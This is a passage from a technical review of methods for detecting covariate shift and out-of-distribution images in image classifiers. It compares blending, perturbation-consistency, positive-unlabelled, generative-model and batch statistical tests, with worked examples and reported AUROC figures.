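| Auxiliary images drawn at random from known classes | 0.897 |
| Reference images of random classes | 0.890 |
| No comparison with reference images | 0.890 |

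MixDiff's gain disappears when the comparison with reference images is removed, or when those images don't come from the predicted class. The choice of auxiliary images hardly matters. DIS is closest to the version of MixDiff without the comparison, which is a reason to doubt that blending alone adds much. This evidence is indirect, though, because DIS uses weaker blends and tracks the original class, while MixDiff's base scores use the whole output for each blend.

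In another version, Lee and colleagues blended CLIP's features instead of its pixels. The average AUROC was 0.887 with MSP and 0.900 with entropy, almost the same as with pixel blending. Logits are linear in the features, so the logits of a feature blend are a weighted average of the two images' logits, apart from any rescaling of the features. The blend therefore contains almost no information about the test image beyond its original logits. MixDiff's gain in this version must come from making better use of those logits, which MSP and entropy each reduce to one number. Because pixel blending performed about the same, its gain may come from the same source.

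All of these tests measure detection of new classes. Lee and colleagues leave domain shift to future work, so their results are not evidence that blending can detect a new style. The comparison step might suit that task well, though. If the classifier correctly labels a sketch of a horse, MixDiff would compare it with photos of horses after blending both with the same images. The class would be the same on both sides, so a consistent difference would probably come from the style.

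### A small change chosen to lower confidence

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also looked for images whose confidence is easy to disturb. Their method, PRO, reverses ODIN's pixel change by following the gradient to lower the score over several small steps, and keeps the lowest value it finds. They argue that confidence falls further for new-class images than for familiar ones, and they measured such a difference on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist disturbances.

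With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and six sets of new-class images, PRO lowered the average FPR95 of MSP from 37.2% to 31.4%, but AUROC rose only from 0.898 to 0.901. DIS likewise improved FPR95 far more than AUROC on PACS. On handwritten digits, though, PRO raised FPR95 from 23.6% to 28.7%. Plain kNN did better on average than PRO with MSP, with an FPR95 of 27.5% and an AUROC of 0.922. The PRO results support the idea that easily lowered confidence can be a warning sign, but changing an image specifically to lower confidence is very different from mixing in a random training photo, and these tests also used new classes.

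### When a changed label tells nothing new

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked when small changes to an image help catch wrong predictions. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes preserve the label and confidence moves by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.90)/2 = 0.87.

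They proved an inequality that limits what such a score can add. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(2)}$. The displacement $\Delta$ is the list of changes in all the logits when the image changes, and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is its length. A change can flip the label only if

$$f_{(1)} - f_{(2)} \leq \sqrt{2} \, \lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

For the label to flip, the top logit and a rival must meet, so the fall in one plus the rise in the other must at least equal the margin. A displacement of a given length closes the gap most when it is split equally between the two logits, which gives the factor $\sqrt{2}$.

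Suppose the margin is 3 and the displacement is (−1, +1), so the top logit falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1. The displacement has length $\sqrt{2}$, and $\sqrt{2}$ times that length is 2, which is less than the margin. The label therefore can't flip, and the top logit still leads by 1. A displacement of (−1.5, +1.5) has length 2.12 and makes the two logits equal, so the bound is exact in this case.

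The original output already contains the margin, so a flip can add information only through the displacement, and only if the displacement tends to differ between right and wrong predictions with the same logits. Kalita and Singh's redundancy condition is that, for images with the same original logits, the displacement doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. When this holds, no score that adds flips and confidence changes to the logits can beat the best possible score from the logits alone.

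The condition was tested on 84 runs with networks trained on ImageNet, with only the last layer retrained. In each run, the images were sorted into ten groups by margin to check whether the size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions within a group. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and only 37 of the 84 runs were above 0.5.

The full comparison covers 201 evaluations on images of objects, scenes and retinas. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions on images without a deliberate shift.

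| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Groups of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

MSP has the higher average in every row. In the first row, it leads by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, label stability alone had an AUROC of 0.508, where chance is 0.5, so it was almost no help in finding the confident mistakes that MSP misses.

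A prediction can also be wrong even when most small changes don't alter it. Kalita and Singh retrained the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images. The classifier then recognized birds and cats only 9% of the time, but on average 82% of the small changes didn't alter its prediction for a bird or cat image.

Averaging confidence worked better than measuring disagreement. For the networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of an image had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. DIS is closer to this average than to the consistency score, because it also averages confidence over altered copies. Its small gains over MSP could therefore come from averaging out some noise in the network's output, rather than from any special sensitivity to the domain. For the thirteen varied networks, however, average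 confidence tied with MSP at 0.865.

### Noise and adversarial images are exceptions

Kalita and Singh expected consistency to help when something has corrupted the original output, and they found two such cases. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of heavy noise, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Noise inflates confidence, and a mild blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. On blurred images, the consistency score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

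A user would need to know about the noise in advance to benefit fully from combining consistency with confidence. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine the two. Its gain on noisy images was 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same noise, 0.009 when it contained only clean images, and 0.002 when it contained other kinds of corruption.

The other exception is adversarial images, which the detectors had to tell apart from clean ones. MSP did worse than guessing because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. At the smallest attack strength, MSP had an AUROC of 0.370, while the consistency score reached 0.829. At a higher strength, an attacker who knew about the detector could push the consistency score's AUROC down to 0.09, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the label, compared with 98% of attacks that didn't try to evade the detector.

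Adversarial images are a poor guide to covariate shift, because adversarial changes are tailored to a single image and a new style isn't. House numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier may be a closer match, although they are also new classes. On these images, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for MSP. A version that used only the faint noise reached 0.910, but Kalita and Singh hadn't predicted this, so it needs a separate test.

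### How much of this applies to DIS

The inequality holds for any classifier and any change to an image, including blending. Suppose a PACS image has a margin of 10 and blending moves its logits by a distance of 2. The top logit still leads every other logit by at least 10 − 2.83 = 7.17. With seven classes, the confidence therefore stays above 0.995, and DIS can hardly differ from MSP for such images. Blending can matter only when it moves the logits by an amount comparable to the margin.

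The redundancy argument also applies to telling in-domain images from out-of-domain ones. If blending affects photos and cartoons with the same original logits in the same way, DIS adds nothing to the best possible score from those logits. Kalita and Singh tested this condition only for errors, so their evidence for it doesn't extend to domain shift. Wrong predictions tend to have small margins, so the margin already contains much of the information about errors. A cartoon can have a margin of any size, so another signal could add more here than it does for errors.

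In one study of chest X-rays, a signal responded to a new domain without revealing errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks at one hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and on images from two hospitals in Vietnam. Heatmaps showed which parts of an X-ray contributed to a finding. For one network, the heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at the second American hospital for five of six findings. But their concentration separated correct from wrong findings there no better than guessing (AUROC 0.487).

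Agreement between predictions on slightly altered copies of an X-ray did not beat confidence at catching errors in that study either. The margin, here the distance between a finding's logit and its threshold, was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and test site. In the sixth, agreement was about as good, at 0.616 against 0.607 for the margin. The shifts were real changes of hospital, so the result supports the view that confidence is hard to beat at failure detection even under covariate shift. It doesn't show whether agreement could be used to tell which hospital an X-ray came from.

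The comparison with DIS is also limited because Kalita and Singh's changes preserve a picture's content, while a blend adds a faint second picture. A stronger change isn't necessarily more informative. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six changes, the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 to 0.755. Gokhale and colleagues use at most 20% of the training image and MixDiff uses up to 87.5%, but nobody has compared these ranges for detecting a new domain.

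### A test at equal confidence

To find out whether DIS adds anything, someone could compare images from different domains that have the same MSP. With a classifier trained on the PACS photos, the test could go as follows:

1. Compute MSP for held-out photos and for cartoons, along with the average loss of confidence under blending.
2. Sort all the images into narrow bands of MSP.
3. Within each band, compute the AUROC for telling photos from cartoons by the loss of confidence alone, on the assumption that cartoons lose more.
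4. Average over the bands, giving more weight to those with more images, and repeat for the art paintings and sketches.

An average AUROC near 0.5 within bands would mean that blending adds nothing to confidence. The gain of 0.007 on PACS suggests a value of roughly 0.57, assuming that a tenth of all pairs of a photo and a shifted image fall in the same band and that DIS orders the remaining pairs as MSP does. Such a weak signal could easily vanish after retraining, so the test would need several training runs. It would also need 64-bit numbers to avoid the rounding ties described earlier.

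Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for new classes, dividing CIFAR-100 images into five intervals of MSP. Within an interval, MixDiff gave new-class images clearly higher uncertainty scores on average than known-class images. This is the best evidence that a blending method can add something to MSP. But MSP could still vary within each interval, and MixDiff's scores may reflect information in the other logits that MSP leaves out.

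A second version of the test should therefore hold all the logits fixed as well. One way is to train a simple model to tell photos from shifted images using the logits, then add the DIS score and see whether the AUROC rises. The training and test images would have to come from different domains, such as sketches for training and cartoons for testing, because Kalita and Singh's gains mostly vanished on kinds of corruption that the combined model hadn't seen. Running both versions with and without MixDiff's reference images would also show whether the comparison step matters as much for new styles as it did for new classes.

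## What helps when more than the classifier's output is available?

Training a classifier to predict the right label encourages it to discard information about the domain, such as lighting, texture and background, that doesn't affect the label. Its final probabilities may therefore be the same for images that look quite different. Someone who runs a classifier can often also use its middle layers, unlabelled images from the place where it is used, a separate model of the training images, examples of the new domain or a whole batch of images at once.

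### How much the output can hide

Suppose texture is the only clue to the domain. Among familiar images, 50% are smooth, 30% medium and 20% rough, and in the new domain the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* uses it to state the lowest error rate that any detector can reach when the two domains are equally common:

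$$R^* = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \lVert P - Q \rVert_{TV}\big).$$

This is the accuracy limit of Ye and colleagues, restated for errors. In the example it is 35%.

Now suppose the classifier gives smooth and rough images the same output. A detector that uses only the output finds the same 70/30 split between groups in both domains, so the distance drops to 0 and the lowest possible error rate rises to 50%, the same as guessing. A layer can merge different inputs, but no later layer can separate them, so the distance never increases as images pass through the classifier.

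Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, stress that a test on a reduced representation of the data can never guarantee to catch every shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, accept this but guess that shifts which vanish completely in the reduced representation are very rare unless someone constructs them on purpose.

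The S-PUNA study (the one with the formula above) gives some evidence on where the information fades. It measured how well 10,000 ImageNet photos separated from 10,000 shifted images after each of the 12 blocks of layers in a vision transformer. The middle blocks, from about the third to the seventh, separated them best. The researchers attribute this to early blocks responding to edges and colours, which many image collections share, and late blocks responding mostly to the class.

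The loss in the late blocks is smaller than this suggests. S-PUNA, a detector that learns from unlabelled images, had an average AUROC of 0.982 with features from block 6 and 0.970 with features from block 11, near the end of the network. The late features still contained most of the information needed to recognize these domains, so post-hoc scores must do poorly in large part because they don't measure the right directions.

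### Unlabelled images from the place of use

People who deploy a classifier can usually collect many new images, but these images aren't labelled as in-domain or shifted. Positive-unlabelled learning can use such data. It trains a classifier on one group of examples known to belong to a class and a second group that mixes members with non-members. S-PUNA (Spectral PU Neighborhood Annotation) applies this method to covariate shift. In the ImageNet tests, it starts with 1,000 images known to be in-domain and a pool of 14,000 unlabelled images, half of which are shifted.

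1. Compute the features of all the images at the sixth block of the transformer.
2. Measure how far each pool image is from its nearest neighbours among the known images. The 30 closest images start an in-domain group and the 30 farthest start a shifted group.
3. For each remaining image, compute the average distance to its 100 nearest neighbours in each group. Subtract the in-domain distance from the shifted one. An image at 0.9 from the in-domain group and 0.4 from the shifted group gets −0.5.
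4. Move the 1,500 images with the highest values into the in-domain group and the 1,500 with the lowest into the shifted group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the spectral entropy of the shifted group falls.
6. Train a small network to tell the two groups apart. This network then scores single images.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a group's features spread over different directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the entropy is

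$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i.$$

Two directions with equal shares give an entropy of 0.69, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The researchers expect the entropy to rise while the shifted group fills its own region of feature space. If the group starts to include in-domain images, it becomes two clouds, and the direction between them becomes dominant, which lowers the entropy.

This doesn't happen for clouds of every shape, although they offer a proof that it does. If the shifted group has a variance of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, its entropy is 0.30. If 5% of the group instead comes from an identical cloud centred 10 units away along the second direction, the variance there rises by 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, to 5.75, and the entropy rises to 0.66. The proof does hold for clouds of the same size that spread equally in all directions. For real features, the result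 is a rule of thumb supported by the experiments.

Those results are far better than any that post-hoc scores have achieved. The table shows AUROCs for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. GenImage contains AI-generated images of ImageNet's classes. The third column shows the highest AUROC among 14 OOD detectors on each set, and the last shows the AUROC of a small network trained on labelled examples from both domains.

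| Shifted images | MSP | Best OOD detector | S-PUNA | Trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.575 | 0.586 (Mahalanobis) | 0.964 | 0.971 |
| GenImage | 0.592 | 0.605 (relative Mahalanobis) | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.670 | 0.871 (ViM) | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.747 | 0.797 (GEN) | 0.997 | 0.999 |

All 14 detectors score between 0.50 and 0.61 on the two sets closest to ordinary photos, much as in the comparison by Mondal and colleagues. A few rows of the comparison look doubtful, because energy, ASH and a related method, SCALE, have identical figures on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R.

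On ImageNet-V2, S-PUNA catches 95% of the shifted images while falsely flagging 17% of the in-domain ones. Total variation distance is at least as large as the gap between those two rates, so it is at least 0.78. The formula for the lowest possible error then gives a rate of at most 11%. The researchers' results show that this distance is large, at least in the middle layers, although they motivate their method by saying that it is close to zero under covariate shift.

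It is less clear what kind of difference S-PUNA detects. It separates even a shrunken version of ImageNet-V2 from TinyImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.999. The two collections are so similar that this result could come from differences in resizing or file compression. Those count as shifts, but detecting them is little evidence that the method can detect a new drawing style or a new hospital. On a more realistic test, S-PUNA used features from the general-purpose network DINOv2 to distinguish driving scenes in normal conditions from scenes in bad weather or poor light, with an AUROC of 0.828.

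S-PUNA also has an advantage over the 14 detectors, since its pool contains 7,000 images of the shift it has to detect. It still performed well when only 5% of the pool was shifted, though its average AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.916. But the method always puts the 30 farthest images into a shifted group, even if nothing in the pool has shifted, so it can't establish whether there is a shift at all. Its performance also depends strongly on the size of that first group. With 100 images instead of 30, the AUROC dropped from 0.97 to 0.72 on ImageNet-R and from 0.96 to 0.50 on ImageNet-V2. A user without labelled examples would have no direct way to notice this failure.

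### A model of the training images

A generative model learns how common different images are, so it can flag unfamiliar ones without a classifier or any labels. The obvious score is the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to an image. Viviers and colleagues built their detector, CovariateFlow, on a normalizing flow, which is a network made entirely of reversible steps. The flow turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ that should follow a bell curve. Because the steps are reversible, it gives the exact likelihood:

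$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) - \sum_k \log |\det J_k|.$$

The first term is the density of $z$ under the bell curve. Each $J_k$ is the matrix of slopes of one step in the mapping from $z$ back to $x$, and its determinant measures how much that step stretches space. If $x = 2z$, the same probability covers twice the range, so the density halves and the log-likelihood falls by 0.69.

Likelihood alone is a poor detector. CovariateFlow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.583 for telling clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, and only 0.255 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The flow tended to give blurred and recoloured images a higher likelihood than clean ones. Flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and neighbouring pixels are easy to predict in a smooth image.

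An image can be too probable to be typical of the training set, just as a sequence of coin tosses can be too probable to be typical of the coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would still suspect a different coin, because ordinary sequences contain about 60 heads.

Viviers and colleagues made two changes. They split each image into a blurred version and the fine detail that blurring removes, and trained the flow to predict the detail from the blurred version. Most camera faults and corruptions alter the detail, so the flow doesn't have to model the whole picture. They also replaced the likelihood with a sum of two distances from normal:

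$$\text{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \rVert - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|.$$

The second fraction uses the size of the log-likelihood's gradient with respect to the pixels. Each $\mu$ is an average over the training images, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. If a blurred image has a log-likelihood 2 standard deviations above average and a gradient size 1.5 below, its score is 3.5. A high score marks the image as shifted, even though its likelihood alone would place it among the most familiar images.

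The combined score raised the AUROC to 0.749 on CIFAR-10 and 0.723 on the ImageNet classes. The best competing method, which measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs the image, reached 0.675 and 0.629. On CIFAR-10, CovariateFlow's AUROC ranged from 0.659 for the mildest corruptions to 0.817 for the most severe. CovariateFlow still accepted about 60% of corrupted images at the usual threshold.

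The main comparison includes only generative models, so it doesn't show whether CovariateFlow beats the confidence of an ordinary classifier on the same images. The tests also cover corruptions but not new styles. A cartoon differs from a photo in its broad shapes and colours as well as its fine detail, and CovariateFlow models only the fine detail, given the broad shapes and colours.

### Examples of the new domain

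The most direct approach is to collect examples of the new domain and train a detector on them. This gives AUROCs from 0.971 to 0.999 in the last column of the S-PUNA table. But a detector trained on one shift may miss another. In S-PUNA's transfer tests, a detector trained on generated images had an AUROC of 0.897 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.726 on corrupted photos. One trained on corrupted photos had an AUROC of 0.628 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.568 on generated images.

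*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) generates its examples instead. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, together with a discriminator that separates real image patches from the autoencoder's output. Rebuilt patches tend to lack fine detail, as blurred photos do, and patches generated from random numbers often have too much of it, as noisy photos do. The autoencoder is also trained to produce patches that the discriminator classifies as real, so its output becomes more realistic and the discriminator has to draw its boundary closer to the real images. Only the discriminator runs at test time.

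DisCoPatch relies on batch normalization, a common step in neural networks that subtracts the average of a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. Caetano and colleagues cut 64 patches from the test image and normalize them as one batch, so the average and standard deviation describe that image alone. They then average the patch scores to get the final score.

Caetano and colleagues call DisCoPatch unsupervised because it needs no real shifted images, while the S-PUNA study calls it supervised because it trains on labelled real and fake patches. On ImageNet-C, the DisCoPatch paper reports an AUROC of 0.972 in its results table and 0.955 in its abstract, but the S-PUNA study measured 0.777. The S-PUNA study also measured 0.906 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.929 on GenImage, far above the post-hoc detectors, but only 0.720 on the artistic images of ImageNet-R, where ViM had 0.871. This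 pattern makes sense if the discriminator learns about processing and fine detail from the fakes, which contain no paintings or sketches.

### Many images at once

A shift often affects every incoming image, for example after a hospital replaces a scanner. A test can then pool evidence from many images, which makes even a weak score useful.

If a score follows a bell curve with the same spread in both domains, and its average is $d$ standard deviations lower on shifted images, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. An AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to $d = 0.36$. At that separation, a threshold that falsely flags 5% of in-domain images lies 1.64 standard deviations below their average and flags only 10% of shifted images. The other 90% are missed, so the FPR95 is 90%, about what MSP had on PACS.

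The average score of $n$ independent images varies much less than a single score, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 300 images that is 0.058, so a gap of 0.36 is 6.2 standard deviations. The table gives the chance of an alarm at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Images in the batch | All images shifted | One in ten shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 16 | 42% | 7% |
| 50 | 81% | 8% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 15% |
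| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 81% |

A batch of 300 images is therefore more than enough if the whole batch has shifted, but far too small if only a tenth of it has. The calculation assumes that the in-domain average is known precisely from a large reference set. It also assumes that the images are independent, so it doesn't apply to successive video frames.

Pooling also helps with cartoons. Under the same assumptions, MSP's AUROC of 0.416 on PACS cartoons corresponds to an average confidence 0.30 standard deviations higher than on photos. Over 300 cartoons, the average is 5.2 standard errors above the average for photos, which a two-sided test would easily flag. The average can still fail on a mixture. In a batch with three cartoons for every sketch, the higher confidence on cartoons almost exactly cancels the lower confidence on sketches.

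Rabanser and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. They run a classifier on reference images and new images, then compare the two sets of softmax probabilities one class at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of reference images but only 45% of new ones have a "horse" probability below 0.1, the gap at that point is 0.25. Ten classes require ten tests, so each test uses a threshold ten times as strict to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

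One study simulated shifts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including noise, rotations, adversarial changes and missing classes. A test on softmax probabilities was the best method overall, and it is convenient because a deployed classifier already computes them. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 25% of shifts when only a tenth of the images had changed, compared with 64% when all had changed. A separate network trained to tell old images from new ones did much worse with few images, detecting 21% of shifts from 100.

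Such tests can miss small shifts, and Ginsberg and colleagues designed Detectron to find them from fewer images. Detectron trains new classifiers to keep the right labels on the training data but disagree with the deployed classifier on the new batch. If the batch resembles the training data, these goals conflict, because fitting the training images also determines the labels a classifier gives the batch. If the batch differs enough that the training data barely constrains its labels, a new classifier can change them with almost no loss of accuracy on the training data.

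Each batch image gets a weight of $1/(n + 1)$ in training, where $n$ is the batch size. With ten images, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, less than one correct training label, so labelling the training data correctly always takes priority. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the batch images that the earlier ones still labelled the same way as the deployed classifier. It then compares the share of disagreements with the shares from 100 in-domain batches, and raises an alarm if the batch's share exceeds 95% of them.

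On tissue images from a new hospital, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials with ten images, compared with 16% for the softmax test and 42% for the best of the other methods. With 50 images, the softmax test reached 87%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set meant to resemble CIFAR-10, the better version of Detectron detected the shift in 92% of trials with 50 images and the softmax test in 12%. Detectron needs a lot of computation because each batch requires training several networks. It is also designed to detect only shifts that could hurt the classifier, so it may correctly not flag sketches that the classifier handles well.

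*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares single-image detectors with tests on windows of images, using aerial photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on one collection fell from 98.2% to 84.4% accuracy on another with the same classes. Six single-image detectors had AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.773 and accepted 83% to 88% of the shifted images. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected more as the window grew. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions, was reliable even with 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed more.

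This fits the calculation, in which averaging a score with MSP's AUROC of 0.724 over 16 images would detect the shift about 96% of the time. However, Almansour and Tonguz define the detection rate on shifted windows only, so it doesn't show how often a test raises false alarms. A window test also needs several images, so a drone that must react to a single frame can't use one. The single-image scores took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds.

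### Shifts that do no harm

With enough images, a test can detect shifts that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently. When they split a set of object photographs by viewing angle, the test also detected a shift, although the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer.

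Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a sharper contrast between two hospitals. They used a version of CLIP trained on tissue images to tell tumours from normal tissue, with slides from three hospitals as the reference and batches of 5,000 images from two others. By every measure they tried, both new hospitals were far outside the normal range. At one, the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25. At the other, it rose slightly, even though the Mahalanobis distance from the reference was about twice as large.

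Average confidence moved in the same direction as performance. Guan and Zhou's confidence index is twice the average distance of the tumour probability from 0.5, so it runs from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model did badly and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They suggest using shift tests as an early warning and confidence to judge whether the shift is harmful. But all 20 batches from each hospital contain the same shift, so the evidence covers only two cases. The PACS cartoons may be a counterexample, since confidence on them is high and accuracy is probably low.
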